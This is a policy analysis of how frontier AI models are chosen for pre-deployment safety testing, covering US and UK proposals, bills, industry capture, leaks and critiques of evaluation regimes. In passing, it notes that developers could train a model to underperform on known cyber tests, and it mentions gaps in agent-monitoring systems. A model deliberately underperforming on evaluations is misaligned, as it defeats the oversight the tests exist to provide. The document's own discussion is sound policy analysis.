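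No member of Congress appears to have proposed choosing models at random, although tax authorities and anti-doping agencies use random selection. GAO randomly matched its chatbots to attack scenarios but did not choose the chatbots at random. Random testing is a poor way to find dangerous models. In the earlier illustration, developers release 30 new models a year and a light screen misses one dangerous model in five. About 22 models pass the screen, including an average of 0.6 dangerous ones. Testing three of the 22 at random would find a missed dangerous model only about 8% of the time.

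Their value lies elsewhere. They are the only way to learn how many dangerous models the screen misses, because they examine models that the screen has cleared. They may also deter carelessness. If a developer releases m models a year and the institute draws each with probability q, the chance that it draws at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

If each release independently has a 10% chance of being drawn for testing, a developer with eight releases a year has a 57% chance of having at least one tested. A developer that does not want its weakest safety work examined then has a reason to improve all of it. Publishing the rule would not help anyone evade it. But if testing is voluntary, a developer can decline when its model is drawn, and those that decline are likely to have something to hide. A government could fix this by writing the draw into its access agreements or by making it law.

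### Published criteria and the FAS plan

Other proposals concern openness. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the classified American process with government decisions on drugs, vehicle safety and environmental permits, which all involve some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually review.

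The comparison with crash tests is fair for the criteria but weaker for the tests themselves. A carmaker that learns the details of a crash test still has to build a stronger car to pass it, whereas a developer could train its model to fail a cyber test it knew about. But an institute could keep its tasks and exact threshold secret and still publish the fields it tests, the weight it gives each criterion and, some months after release, the models it considered but chose not to test.

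The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) proposed a more specific remedy in October 2026. It would amend Trump's order, under which the NSA Director both sets and applies the threshold. The Pentagon would appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are private non-profit or university-run organisations that work mainly for the government. The plan names four: MITRE's national security centre, the communications and computing centre of the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Federal officials with security clearance would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services for government use. NIST would also publish criteria for who may become a trusted partner, based on an organisation's function.

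The FAS argues that the centres do not depend on developers for money because their contracts restrict outside work. It acknowledges that an extra assessor adds time and expense, but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure premises, technical staff and Pentagon contracts.

This would provide a competent second opinion on the NSA's judgement and deal with the conflict of interest that private evaluators have. The centres would be less independent of the government, because the department that oversees the NSA is also their main customer. An assessor could catch a badly designed test but might hesitate to tell the Pentagon that it had favoured a company. The order would still focus on cyber capability, and developers could still decline to submit a model. In the example, the plan would make the result for A more reliable but wouldn't help anyone reach E or notice F.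 The criteria for trusted partners are the easier part to adopt, because they would reveal nothing about the tests.

### The record of voluntary schemes

Voluntary testing is quick to set up and easy to change, and companies that cooperate willingly may offer more than a law would require. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Narayan, the AI minister, defended voluntary testing to Parliament on 8 July, saying that UK AISI already had pre-deployment access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight weeks later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute.

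Evidence on other promises is mixed at best. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments they made in 2023. The scores reflect what companies disclosed, so a company that kept a promise without documenting it would have scored badly. An outside review in July 2026 found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols, according to Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The White House Accord of September relies on the same kind of promise, but the text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

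### A statutory duty in Britain

Narayan also told Parliament that the government's approach could eventually include legislation. No bill appears to have followed by early December, and the evaluations the prime minister offered on 30 November were voluntary for companies.

Lawmakers would have to decide what a compulsory test covers. eWeek points out that the requirement could cover only the base model, or an agent with tools, passwords and internet access. An agent is closer to what caused the year's incidents, but a model can run inside thousands of different agents. Testing one agent with realistic tools, chosen by the institute, would be a workable compromise.

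Parliament could make testing a condition of offering a model in Britain, as the EU does with its own duties, but the law's reach would be limited. It would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered it only to American organisations. It would have covered GPT-6 Astra, which UK AISI tested anyway. A law would protect access to products sold in Britain, but access to the newest American models would still depend on negotiation with Washington. Google DeepMind is the main exception, because it does much of its research in London and a law could apply to models it develops there. The law could also help if a company offered a model to British customers but refused to give the institute access.

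### An industry-run regulator in the United States

In the summer of 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an independent regulator that would give AI companies a significant say over safety reviews. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The Straits Times reported that he proposed it partly because companies had complained about ad hoc reviews, and that it resembled a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. By August it was unclear whether Trump's order would include the plan, and no such regulator appears to exist yet.

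An industry body could pay salaries that CAISI can't and hire people who know how the models work. But a body modeled on FINRA could easily lack some of FINRA's important features. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. It also has thousands of member firms, so no single firm dominates. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that only five to ten American companies develop frontier models. If each paid a share of the budget and had a vote, two or three of them could decide which rivals' models to test. The idea is defensible if membership is compulsory and a government body, perhaps CAISI, can order tests the members don't want, but without those conditions it would be a more elaborate voluntary scheme.

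### Bills in Congress

Congress had passed none of the main proposals by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table adds two House bills with narrower aims.

| Bill | Who would test | Power to stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
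|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Government evaluators working inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block a release | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | New Senate bill |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models | Revision of a July bill; the Republican co-author has not joined it |
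| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | NSA | Release generally waits for NSA recommendations | Introduced on 10 November; before two House committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Nobody | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown | Introduced on 23 July; in committee |

Of the proposed rules, the SAFE AI Act would do most to change who chooses the models to test. Under most arrangements, the developer decides which model to offer and when. The Act would put government evaluators inside the company, where they would see models in progress and could choose among them, including those meant only for internal deployment. Some evidence suggests that such access helps evaluators find problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR spent time inside Anthropic in March 2026 examining the company's systems for monitoring its own agents, and found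 several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This was a single assessment of a company that had agreed to it, and a reluctant company might reveal less.

Staffing would be a problem because placing two evaluators in each of ten companies would take 20 people, at least half of CAISI's likely staff. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors describe the bill as a minimum that states may exceed, with civil penalties for violations. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three but criticise its timetable because most measures would take effect only after 18 months. If it became law in early 2027, routine testing would start in the second half of 2028. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once.

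Adam Schiff, the California senator behind the MONITOR Act, called in September for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). His bill would in effect require a licence for each advanced model. It leaves less choice about which models to test than the other proposals do, because untested models could not be sold, but it would need enough approved testers to avoid a queue.

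The American AI Security Act would deal with queues differently, by letting developers go ahead if the NSA missed its review deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would have to give the agency each covered model before release, and again after a substantial modification, for a review of cyber, chemical, biological and radiological risks. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension.

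This protects companies from indefinite delay, but the NSA would still have to choose what to review. If 30 models a year qualify and each has two substantial updates, there would be 90 reviews. At 30 days each, they would keep seven or eight teams busy all year. With four teams, about half of the models and updates would reach the market unreviewed. The published summaries contain no criteria for choosing. The bill would be better with a published order of priority, or with a short automated test for models that would otherwise go unexamined.

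The AI Kill Switch Act shows how easily a definition can leave out cases it is meant to cover. The bill covers a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and an operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but it would not have covered that break-in, which began during a structured test and involved a model not yet available outside OpenAI. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year.

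Republicans and Democrats have also argued about whether a federal law should override state ones. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as outside audits. According to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, a draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in September would have done the same, and would have combined a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would all leave stronger state laws in place.

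Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan laws but calls their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). A compulsory federal testing law in 2027 is therefore possible but unlikely unless Trump changes his mind or another serious incident shifts votes.

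California may move first. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations under which the state would set safety standards, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. The recommendations are not law, and the legislature returns on 7 December. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), Newsom has also told state agencies to speed up two laws he signed this year, one on independent verification organisations and one creating a registry of AI auditors. Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that California matters more than Congress because its governor and legislature broadly agree. He is campaigning for the plan, but he is right that it faces no hostile veto. Illinois has already passed a law requiring yearly independent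 audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

### The cost to small firms

A full test costs a small company proportionately much more than a large one. Assuming, as earlier, 80 evaluator-weeks, 44 working weeks a year and $250,000 per employee, the staff time costs about $455,000. That is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and about 9% for a start-up that earns $5 million. A review of 30 to 60 days also hurts a start-up more if it has only one product.

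Most of the bills exempt small developers, so a small team could release a highly capable model without testing. It would be better for the government to pay for the test, as UK AISI does, leaving the developer with only the delay and the work of granting access. Shared testing can also cut costs. When Scale AI became an outside evaluator for the US institute in 2025, it announced in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* that developers of any size could test a model once and share the results with institutes in several countries. Scale was selling the service, and there is no public count of small developers that used it.

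The proposal that would burden small firms most came from Representative Pramila Jayapal in October. It would require every AI company to obtain a charter, from Congress if the company is worth $1 billion or more and from a new federal authority if it is worth less. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear how many small firms would need a charter. Jayapal has not introduced the framework as a bill.

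### Capture by the large companies

Large developers have a commercial interest in the rules, because a rule that burdens their open-weight rivals would help them. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of the large developers' views on safety are sincere, but that the companies are vulnerable to cheaper open-weight rivals (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*).

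Companies can also weaken a rule by helping to write it. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and wrote that it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

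On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a tougher outline. It included independent testing, a government power to block unsafe models, employee-like access for evaluators, and risk assessments before training or internal deployment. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar still thought it too weak and wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Public criticism seems to have changed the company's position, which is a reason to debate the rules in public.

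Evaluators can also have conflicts of interest. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 reports that developers published with new models. Companies ran 68% of them internally, and some of the outside evaluators took money from developers whose models they helped to assess. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht warns that opponents will point out that the organisations lobbying for compulsory tests stand to earn money from them. He suggests that evaluators provide only technical services and that institutes or civil society groups, which have no financial stake, decide where to use them. If an official or a lottery assigned evaluators and a common fund paid them, developers would lose their power over them. The FAS plan achieves something similar for cyber tests.

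### Leaks

Every organisation that receives an unguarded model adds to the risk of theft. If each has an independent 1% chance of losing a copy in a given year, the chance that at least one of five will do so is about 5%. The 1% is made up, but the risk would grow in much the same way with any real figure. This counts against schemes that add a federal tester, a state tester and a private auditor for the same model.

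*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) addresses the conflict between evaluators' need for access and developers' wish to protect their secrets. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions from developers. Testing through a controlled interface on the developer's servers protects the model's weights, but it exposes the questions unless the developer cannot see the evaluators' activity. The EU can make a company switch off logging, which addresses this exposure. Doing the in-depth tests at one secure site and sharing the findings would also reduce the risk of exposure, though everyone would then depend on that site's evaluators.

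Fear of leaks can also be used as an excuse to hide bad results. *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, a commentary in Financial Express, proposes that evaluators control their own conclusions, companies correct factual errors, and an independent reviewer with security expertise decides what to withhold. The public version would still include the conclusion and the reasons for any redaction. This division of labour is sensible, provided the parties agree to it before the test starts.

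### Tests as false reassurance

Some critics oppose the whole approach. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that when experts disagree about how dangerous a technology is, developers should have to show that it is safe, whereas a testing regime makes outsiders show that it is dangerous. Evaluators themselves admit that the science is limited. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure results mean much outside the test setting.

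The objection is strongest against schemes that let an untested model go ahead by default, as the American AI Security Act does once the NSA runs out of time. It is weaker against a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's, where the developer needs approval. But licensing needs a safety standard that a model can be shown to meet, and researchers do not yet agree on one. Under any of these schemes, institutes can limit false reassurance by publishing which models they did not test and how deeply they tested the rest.
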